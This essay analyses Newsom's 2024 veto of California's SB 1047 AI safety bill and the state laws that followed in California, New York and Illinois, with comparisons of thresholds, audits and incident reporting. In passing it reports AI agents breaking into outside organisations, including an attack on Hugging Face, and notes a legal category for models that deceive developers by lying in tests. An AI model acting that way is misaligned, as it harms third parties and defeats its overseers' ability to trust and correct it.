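A governor also answers for the whole state's economy. California's budget depends heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom work in technology or invest in it. A governor would worry about many AI companies leaving even if that were unlikely, while a legislator from a farming district could mostly ignore the risk.

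After losing in both houses, a bill's opponents need to persuade only the governor, who in California cannot change the bill's wording. While Newsom was considering SB 1047, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that Meta had hosted events to rally San Francisco startups against it. Wiener held a virtual press conference at which the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors urged Newsom to sign.

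Californians who supported the bill in polls also had little power over Newsom. Term limits barred him from running for governor again, so they could not vote him out over a veto. If he ran for president in 2028, as most observers expected, he would need voters and donors across the country.

### What Newsom said while he was deciding

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed SB 1047 on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. Benioff is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

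Newsom's main worry was that California would lose its lead in AI. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He wanted regulation that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". Fortune (2024) quoted him on the bill's "outsized impact" and its possible chilling effect on open-source developers. He also said he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

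The veto message does not mention open source, which Newsom had raised earlier, so it isn't a complete list of what was on his mind. His staff may have decided that the August amendments had weakened the point, or he may have raised it mainly because he was speaking to a technology audience.

### The veto message, argument by argument

In his veto message, California Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected which models to regulate by their computation and cost. He also had several objections that would have applied however the bill selected them.

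One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it ignored how people used a model. It did not consider whether a system worked in a "high-risk" environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This description is roughly right, because the bill would have applied to a covered model even if its developer sold it only for writing emails. But the harms the bill addressed depend much less on the setting than discrimination in hiring does. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask the same general chatbot that other people use for their emails.

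Critics also disputed the word "stringent". The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly told developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates the bill, which also prohibited releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom next argued that regulation had to be based on evidence, particularly "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. He did not say how much evidence would be enough. The bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to test their models and keep detailed records. The institute was also a less dependable source than he expected. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name.

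His last general objection was that rules must keep pace with the technology. This is a good reason to keep detailed technical requirements out of a statute, but SB 1047's main standard was reasonable care, which courts could have applied more or less strictly as the field learned what worked.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that there must be clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in addressing national security risks. He also contradicted OpenAI's main argument against the bill by writing that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

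A voter who liked the idea of safety rules but knew little about SB 1047 could have read all this and thought the governor agreed. This made the veto less risky for him than one would expect from the polls.

Wiener replied that the principles bound nobody. He wrote that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" because Congress was paralysed, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Newsom had cited California's 32 leading AI companies when explaining why he took regulation seriously. The sponsoring organisations, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same 32 companies in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) as the reason the veto was a setback for the whole world.

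On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 896. It required the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (California Governor's Office, 2024). Newsom told the office to study water systems next, then communications. SB 1047 would have put the duties on developers rather than a state agency.

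### Five explanations for the veto

The veto message gives Newsom's official reasons. Other people suspected that he feared losing companies, gave in to lobbyists and donors, listened to Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, or was preparing to run for president. He may have had several of these motives at once, and any of them would have led to a veto in September 2024, so his later decisions are better evidence of which ones mattered.

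California requires companies to report their total lobbying spending and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each bill. The filings can therefore show that a company lobbied on SB 1047, but they don't show what its lobbyists told the governor. Brice described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the industry, and nobody seriously disputes that there was one. It is harder to show that the campaign changed Newsom's mind, since he might have agreed with the lobbyists anyway.

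The evidence about donors is mostly opinion. Jim Ross ran Newsom's first campaign for mayor of San Francisco in 2003. Ten months after the veto, he told The San Francisco Standard that Newsom would need $40 million to $100 million to run for president and would have to get it from AI people in California (*Newsom had big plans to regulate AI. Trump said*, 2025). Ross knows how Newsom raises money, but he did not claim to know why Newsom vetoed the bill.

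There is better evidence that Newsom worried about companies leaving, because he came close to saying so at Dreamforce. Startups had warned that they would stop building AI or leave California if they could be liable for what other people did with their programs. Leaving would not have exempted them from the bill, but a governor might still fear that annoyed founders would start their next companies elsewhere, and he could not easily check whether their warnings were serious.

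Pressure from national Democrats is probably the weakest explanation for the veto. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill and Pelosi criticised it, but 46 Democrats in the Assembly had voted for it. Newsom would have disappointed prominent members of his party either way. Pelosi's opposition may have made the veto easier to defend, but nobody has produced evidence that it was decisive.

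| Explanation | What it predicted about SB 53 in 2025 | What it predicted about 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement over policy | He would sign a bill that met his objections. SB 53 met some of them | He would accept stricter rules as evidence of danger grew |
| Fear of companies leaving | He would sign a bill that the main companies could easily live with | He would accept stricter rules once companies gained little by leaving |
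| Lobbying and donors | He would sign a weak bill or none | He would stay close to what the largest AI companies wanted |
| Pelosi and other Democrats | He would veto it only if they objected again | Little |
| Presidential ambition | He would sign something he could take credit for without angering donors | He would move towards voters once they cared about AI |

### What he signed in 2025

SB 53 was a much lighter bill, with a fine of $1 million per violation, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). Newsom said it protected communities while letting the industry "continue to thrive". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

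SB 53 still selected frontier models by how much computation developers used to train them. If Newsom had considered that a fatal flaw, he should have vetoed it too. He seems to have cared more about what a law required of developers than about how it chose which ones to cover. That could reflect an ordinary policy disagreement or a wish to save the companies money.

Some technology companies opposed SB 53 and wanted federal rules instead, so Newsom was not just doing what the industry asked when he signed it. But Anthropic supported the bill, and the largest developers already did much of what it required. A governor who feared that companies would leave the state could sign it fairly comfortably, and so could one who wanted both donations from AI investors and an achievement to mention in a presidential debate.

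### The turn in September 2026

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 returned to some of the ideas in SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom asked two agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, outside evaluations and independent checks of companies' safety frameworks. He also wanted companies to report more kinds of incident in which they lost control of a model. The agencies had until 16 November.

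The order imposed none of this. It only called for a study of whether a kill switch was feasible, according to the Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, a summary of Al Jazeera's reporting, included the views of two outside experts. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said that SB 1047 had been more specific and had required safeguards before training began. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought Newsom was showing attention to AI's risks without intending radical restrictions.

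The proposals became tougher in November. Newsom's panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The final SB 1047 had only required developers to be able to shut down their models, so on this point Newsom was promoting a more direct state power than the bill he had vetoed would have created. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors, and perhaps assign them to companies, because auditors have reason to stay on good terms with companies that hire them.

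This fits sincere disagreement fairly well. In 2024 Newsom asked for evidence, and by September 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations. If he meant what he said in the veto message, this should have changed his mind at least a little.

It also fits the economic explanation. New York and Illinois had passed laws like California's, so companies had less to gain by leaving the state, and the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slower pace. The lobbying explanation fits less well. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the two auditing bills Newsom signed that month, and that the companies were already working on their own kill switches. The lobbying explanation still holds in part, because a company willing to build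 a kill switch may still object to a state official using it.

Newsom's ambition seems to explain the timing of the order best. That week, two other possible candidates also took up AI: Kamala Harris called for slowing advanced AI development, and Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, promoted his state's law. Newsom criticised Trump and Congress by name in his announcement. But ambition may be too flexible an explanation. It can explain the veto as an appeal to donors and the order as an appeal to voters, and it could have explained almost any decision in between.

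Newsom also had little time left in office to face the consequences of what he proposed. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left. Newsom thought his successor, Xavier Becerra, would get it done anyway, but "five, six months later", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). On 1 December he said he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that he bristled when asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, and said he was doing his job. If the bills pass in 2027, Newsom can claim some of the credit, while Becerra will have to deal with the companies.

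The simplest explanation of this record, though it is my interpretation and not evidence, is that Newsom worried about catastrophic risk but in 2024 worried more about damaging an industry the state depended on.

That is an inference from his speeches and the bills he signed. Lobbyists probably reinforced the worry, since it was what they talked about, but no public evidence shows that they created it.

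### The chatbot bill he vetoed in 2025

Newsom vetoed a different kind of popular AI bill, Assembly Bill 1064, two weeks after signing SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. It was not an AI safety bill in SB 1047's sense, but it involved the same governor and many of the same companies.

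By then Bauer-Kahan had made concessions. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) reported that the Senate had removed several provisions that drew opposition and limited the bill to the worst harms. Technology companies fought it anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reported that they spent millions on lobbying in Sacramento that year and warned that they might leave the state. TechNet, a trade group, ran social media advertisements asking the public to tell Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would hurt innovation and leave students behind.

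Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, put pressure on him from the other side. She had appeared with Bauer-Kahan at a rally for child safety measures and called regulation "essential", according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October. He wrote that he shared its aim but feared it would end up keeping minors away from AI tools altogether. As with SB 1047, he signed a milder bill on the same subject, SB 243, which required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot was not a real person and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, noted that the governor's office took part in discussions of SB 243 and that several child safety groups dropped their support as legislators weakened it.

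Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, said in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* that Newsom was "clearly" under tremendous pressure from the industry. He certainly was, but this does not prove that his stated reason was false. Under the bill, a company that cannot guarantee its chatbot's behaviour might well have shut out every user under 18.

### From the veto to Adam's Law

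A governor cannot veto a law that voters pass. A week after the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media and its allies filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the bill, responded with its own measure, which CalMatters described as largely reflecting existing law. Under the terms of both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail.

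In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their ballot measures, a move that KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called surprising. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI feared voters would approve a ban, LAist reported. Others worried that a weak compromise might be hard to strengthen, because legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure later. A coalition of child safety and technology policy groups objected, and the partners halted the effort, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

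The legislature returned to the subject and passed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the law limits how long minors can use companion chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also requires yearly risk assessments and independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

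OpenAI supported the law and praised it for combining protection with "continued access to useful AI tools". Newsom had written in his veto message that he wanted to preserve access, so the episode supports the view that he meant it. The ballot measure probably also helped by giving OpenAI a reason to negotiate, though a year of news about Raine's death would have put pressure on everyone anyway.

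Newsom signed a second bill that day, AB 1709, which bars platforms from offering users under 16 "addictive" features such as autoplay. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that technology trade groups had opposed it. So by 2026 he was willing to disappoint the industry, at least on child safety, which voters understood far better than the risks of frontier models.

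### How Hochul bargained over the RAISE Act

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislative leaders pass a second bill early the next year with agreed changes, called chapter amendments. California's governor doesn't have this way to change a bill.

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Kathy Hochul negotiated over it during part of the autumn and December. She proposed replacing most of the text with wording based on California's SB 53. The deal she reached with the legislature used that law as its model but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days. It also created an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

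Supporters gave up a lot in return. The final law omits the original bill's ban on developers releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul faced many of the same arguments about innovation as Newsom, but she was preparing to run for re-election in 2026, and opponents could have used an outright veto against her. She also didn't need to veto the bill, because she could turn to the text of SB 53, which Newsom, a fellow Democrat, had signed and several companies could accept. Without chapter amendments, she would have had to either sign the full bill or veto it, and she might have vetoed it.

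### Virginia's veto

Virginia's House Bill 2094 would have regulated AI by use, an approach closer to the one Newsom had seemed to want in 2024. Companies that developed or used AI to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, would have had to assess and limit the risk of discrimination. The bill did not deal with large-scale catastrophes.

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March 2025 after Democrats narrowly passed it. In his veto message, he argued that the bill would reduce jobs and investment in the state, that its rigid framework did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that it would most burden small firms without large legal departments. He thought existing discrimination and privacy laws already gave people some protection.

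A bill that focused on high-risk uses met much the same response as one that did not. This gives supporters of SB 1047 reason to doubt that a different way of choosing what to regulate would have been enough to save it. The comparison is limited because Youngkin was generally more sceptical of business regulation than Newsom, and he rejected the bill's details without endorsing its approach.

| Bill | What the governor could do | The governor's next election | Result |
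|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sign, veto, or let it become law | Barred from another term, likely to run for president | Veto, then a lighter law a year later |
| AB 1064, California, 2025 | Sign, veto, or let it become law | Barred from another term, likely to run for president | Veto, then a different law eleven months later |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Sign on condition of later changes | Re-election in 2026 | Signed in a weaker form |
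| HB 2094, Virginia, 2025 | Sign, veto, or propose amendments | Barred from a second term in a row | Veto |

Cost to the industry was an issue in every case, but the governors had different options. Youngkin could have sent HB 2094 back with amendments but vetoed it instead, which suggests that he objected to the whole bill. Newsom could not send bills back with amendments, so his vetoes of SB 1047 and AB 1064 are weaker evidence that he rejected everything in them.

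### How an expected veto changes a bill

A governor influences many bills that he never vetoes, because authors weaken them in advance to avoid a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that an author values a strict bill at 10 and expects a 30% chance of a signature, and values a weaker version at 6 with a 70% chance. If a veto leaves the author with nothing, the strict bill is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average and the weaker one 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the author should weaken the bill.

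The answer can change if a veto leads to something later, such as a new bill or a ballot measure. If that later result has value *v*, the strict bill is worth 3 + 0.7*v* and the weaker one 4.2 + 0.3*v*, so the strict bill is better whenever *v* is more than 3. A bill's author who expects a veto to lead to something useful may sensibly send the governor a bill he will probably reject.

Legislators have to guess what the governor will accept. Wiener cut back SB 1047 in August 2024 partly to improve its chances with Newsom, and Bauer-Kahan's bill was narrowed in the Senate, but Newsom vetoed both. After the second veto, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025) that his group needed a better understanding of the governor's concerns. Newsom had reason not to say early what he would sign, since a bill's author would then have no reason to concede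 anything further.

Becerra has been more explicit, saying in November 2026 that he intended to move quickly to put "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law. Legislators drafting bills for 2027 therefore have less reason to leave those provisions out than Wiener had in 2024, although Becerra has not yet seen the text of a bill or heard all the lobbying on it.

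## How a vetoed bill shaped later safety thresholds

A vetoed bill can still affect later laws in several ways, all of which happened with SB 1047 between 2024 and 2026. Legislators elsewhere can copy its wording, and drafters can learn from the governor's veto message what to avoid. A governor who has just rejected a popular bill may also commission a study to show that he takes the problem seriously. People also tend to judge each new bill against the vetoed one.

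The vetoed bill's influence is easiest to trace in the thresholds, because numbers can be compared directly from one text to the next. An AI safety law needs one threshold for the developers it covers and another for the harm it aims to prevent.

### The question in the veto message

In his veto message, published by the Office of the Governor of California, Newsom described the choice as whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computation used to develop them, or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so.

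In his veto message, the governor objected to the bill's threshold but proposed no other number and no test of actual risk. Anyone who took the message literally would have had to work out how to tell that a model was dangerous before its developer had trained it.

### The California report

Newsom gave part of this problem to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which he convened after the veto. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft of its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

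The group called its approach "trust, but verify". Developers would keep managing the risks of their own models but would have to disclose enough for others to check. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the report's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The group was less critical of thresholds than Newsom had been. It considered them imperfect but necessary, and thought training computation worked best when combined with other measures. SB 1047 had already combined computation with cost, so the group was hardly rejecting the bill's design.

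The group also wrote that, since its March draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of models. Newsom had asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. After his own experts reported that the evidence was growing, he would have found it harder to reject another bill for lack of evidence.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was modest at first. In June, Stein and Harris (2025) described it in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* as reviving two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added safety rules for developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the governor's report had "perhaps" given him the green light. That seems likely given the timing,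 but Wiener had wanted such rules since 2023, so the report probably changed mainly his view of whether they could pass.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

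A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

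Frontier developers with less revenue have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the clause that sets fines names only large developers, so it is unclear how the state would punish a smaller one that ignored these duties.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to set out the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model able to pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions that would follow. This partly answers Newsom's question, because computation and revenue determine who has to write a framework, while tested capabilities determine what precautions a model needs. But the law does not specify how safe a model must be, and the company chooses its own thresholds and could set them very high. The main restraint is publicity, though the company can also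 be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own rules.

An earlier version of the law required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The late date was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement, which was the main check on whether companies were telling the truth, before the bill was signed. It also widened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from death or serious injury to more than 100 people to more than 50.

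### New York's two texts

The law firm Foley & Lardner wrote in 2024 that SB 1047 could become a model for other legislatures even if it failed in California. The bill did become a model for New York's RAISE Act, in the version that passed in June 2025.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model using the same thresholds as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, also priced at average cloud rates when training began. Its reportable incidents included the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model, in nearly the same words as SB 1047. Its maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million equal what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model just above the cost threshold. So many matches are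 very unlikely if the two bills were drafted independently.

New York's legislators replaced SB 1047's undefined term "mass casualties" with a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, and doubled the threshold for property damage from $500 million to $1 billion. They also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. This responded directly to the worry about small, dangerous models, though the New York bill's duties still applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models.

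Most of this text did not last. Governor Hochul wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has California's thresholds and no longer includes the distillation rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

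New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which SB 1047 had also included. It added requirements that large developers file a statement identifying their owners before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and that they pay a share of the oversight office's costs.

### Illinois and the missing zeros

Illinois copied the template in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states.

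The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than $1 billion in property damage, not $1 million as WTOP reported. The $1 billion figure appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text before the governor signed it, and both Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) give it for the enacted law. With a $1 million threshold, a fairly ordinary cyberattack could have counted as a catastrophic risk.

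WTOP also reported that the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine gives 1 January 2027. The dates probably differ because the legislature's text required developers to file statements with the state from 2027 but did not require frameworks or audits until 2028.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit, which SB 1047 had also required but California had dropped. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The amended New York text contains no rule requiring a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, although WTOP reported that it does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE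 Act)* lists audits among the provisions that the state removed.

### The provisions side by side

The Illinois column follows the legislature's text from before the governor signed it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
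| Cost or revenue | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties | Over $100 million to train the model, or over $5 million if distilled | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
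| Reportable incidents | Include stolen weights, failed controls and models acting without a request | Mainly incidents that cause death or injury, plus dangerous deception of the developer | Close to SB 1047 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
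| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Liability to the state | Up to 10% of the training computation's cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

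SB 53's property damage threshold is twice SB 1047's, but it replaces the vague "mass casualties" with a fairly low number of people, so the harm figures alone don't show which text is strictest. The definitions also differ in their effects. SB 1047's would have helped determine which models a developer could release, while SB 53's mostly determines which risks a company has to write about.

The rows on audits, shutdown and release show that drafters followed the veto message loosely. Newsom had criticised the size threshold, but every later text kept one. His message did not single out the shutdown duty for criticism, yet no later law includes it. Opponents had attacked that duty throughout the summer of 2024, and their campaign probably did more than the veto message to keep it out of later laws.

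### The vetoed bill as a measure of strictness

Commentators have used SB 1047 as a standard of comparison since its veto. The law firm Goodwin, which had no stake in the bill, called SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law" in its alert on SB 53, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, similarly called SB 53 its "weaker sequel".

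Supporters can use the comparison to argue that a law does too little, and a governor can use it to present the same law as moderate. The comparison is a little unfair to SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 requires companies to report certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer, for example by lying during routine testing about how well its safeguards work. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first, and SB 1047 had no category for such cases.

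### Does a size threshold make sense?

Newsom was right that computation is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's skill with a fraction of the computation, and a model trained only on biological data might be dangerous in biology but useless for anything else. The California Legislature conceded the point in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. Newsom signed the bill, although it left his objection to be addressed later.

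Newsom's objection that the bill left out small, dangerous models is a reason to regulate more models, yet in the same sentence he worried about curtailing innovation, a passage that thezvi quoted with some exasperation. A law that covered those models would have to reach small companies, which nearly everyone in the debate wanted to spare.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the size rule protected small firms and that the state could update the rule as technology changed. On the first point, thezvi explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer spending less than $100 million on training had almost no duties, and that changing this would have taken another law. Both replies are accurate, but they weaken each other because the fixed cost threshold that reassured startups also limited what the state could update.

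SB 53 is harder to update because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria tend to favour measures like computation and revenue.

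Revenue is the simplest alternative. Companies already calculate it, and a startup with few sales can be sure it is exempt from the full duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold anything.

A capability threshold would address Newsom's objection most directly. The law would apply to a model if evaluators found that it could, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon. But the results would come only after training, too late to decide who must protect a model from theft while it is being trained. Somebody would also have to test small models to find out which ones the law covered, so small firms would bear some of the burden. And a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to run weak tests.

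Regulating AI by use would mean setting rules for particular activities, such as hiring or medical care. Thezvi argued that companies could then build unsafe systems and tell people what not to do with them, with no way to enforce those rules on users, let alone on the systems. This argument is strong for catastrophic risks, since a terrorist will ignore a rule about permitted uses, but much weaker for hiring and lending, where the users are businesses that a regulator can inspect.

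The most sensible design is probably to use a measure that is easy to apply to decide who has to test their models, and a capability measure to decide what they must do next. SB 53 has roughly this structure, but its first measure leaves out some capable developers, and companies set the capability measure themselves.

### Three models under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

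A hypothetical startup earned $40 million last year and spends $120 million to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have covered the model. Under SB 53, the startup would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework.

Now suppose that the price of computation falls to $40 million per 10^26 operations. An established company with $3 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. SB 53 covers this company fully. SB 1047 would not have covered the model, because at that price a developer would need 2.5 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. Falling prices would have raised the amount of computation needed for coverage under SB 1047 every year unless the legislature acted.

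Finally, the same company distils one of its frontier models into a small one, using 6 × 10^24 operations, which cost $6 million at the original price.

| Model | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and the current New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $120 million | Covered | Covered | Light duties only |
| Established company, 2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
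| Established company, distilled model, $6 million | Not covered | Covered, if the company had spent over $100 million on frontier models | Not covered |

None of these rules is simply stricter than the others about who it covers. If a small startup had distilled the same model, none would have covered the startup. Newsom's objection described this case best.

SB 53 also settled a dispute about open-source models by placing no duties on small firms that download a large model and fine-tune it. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, 10^26 computing operations of its own. The exemption is a relief for startups, but it also covers anyone who strips out a model's safeguards with little computing power.

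### The threshold for incidents

Thresholds also determine which incidents a company must report to the state, and SB 53's soon looked too narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control must be reported only if it results in death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis shows that a late amendment limited some categories to incidents that caused harm.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether the law required a report. Nobody was known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and whether that exclusion applied was arguable. The RAISE Act as passed would have fitted the case better. It required a report when a model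 acted on its own, "other than at the request of a user", and the behaviour gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar category. A few months before the attack, New York's amendments replaced the RAISE Act's list of reportable incidents with California's.

### The order and the recommendations of 2026

In an order of 18 September 2026, Newsom brought together a small group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws and told state agencies to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing laws he had signed earlier that month.

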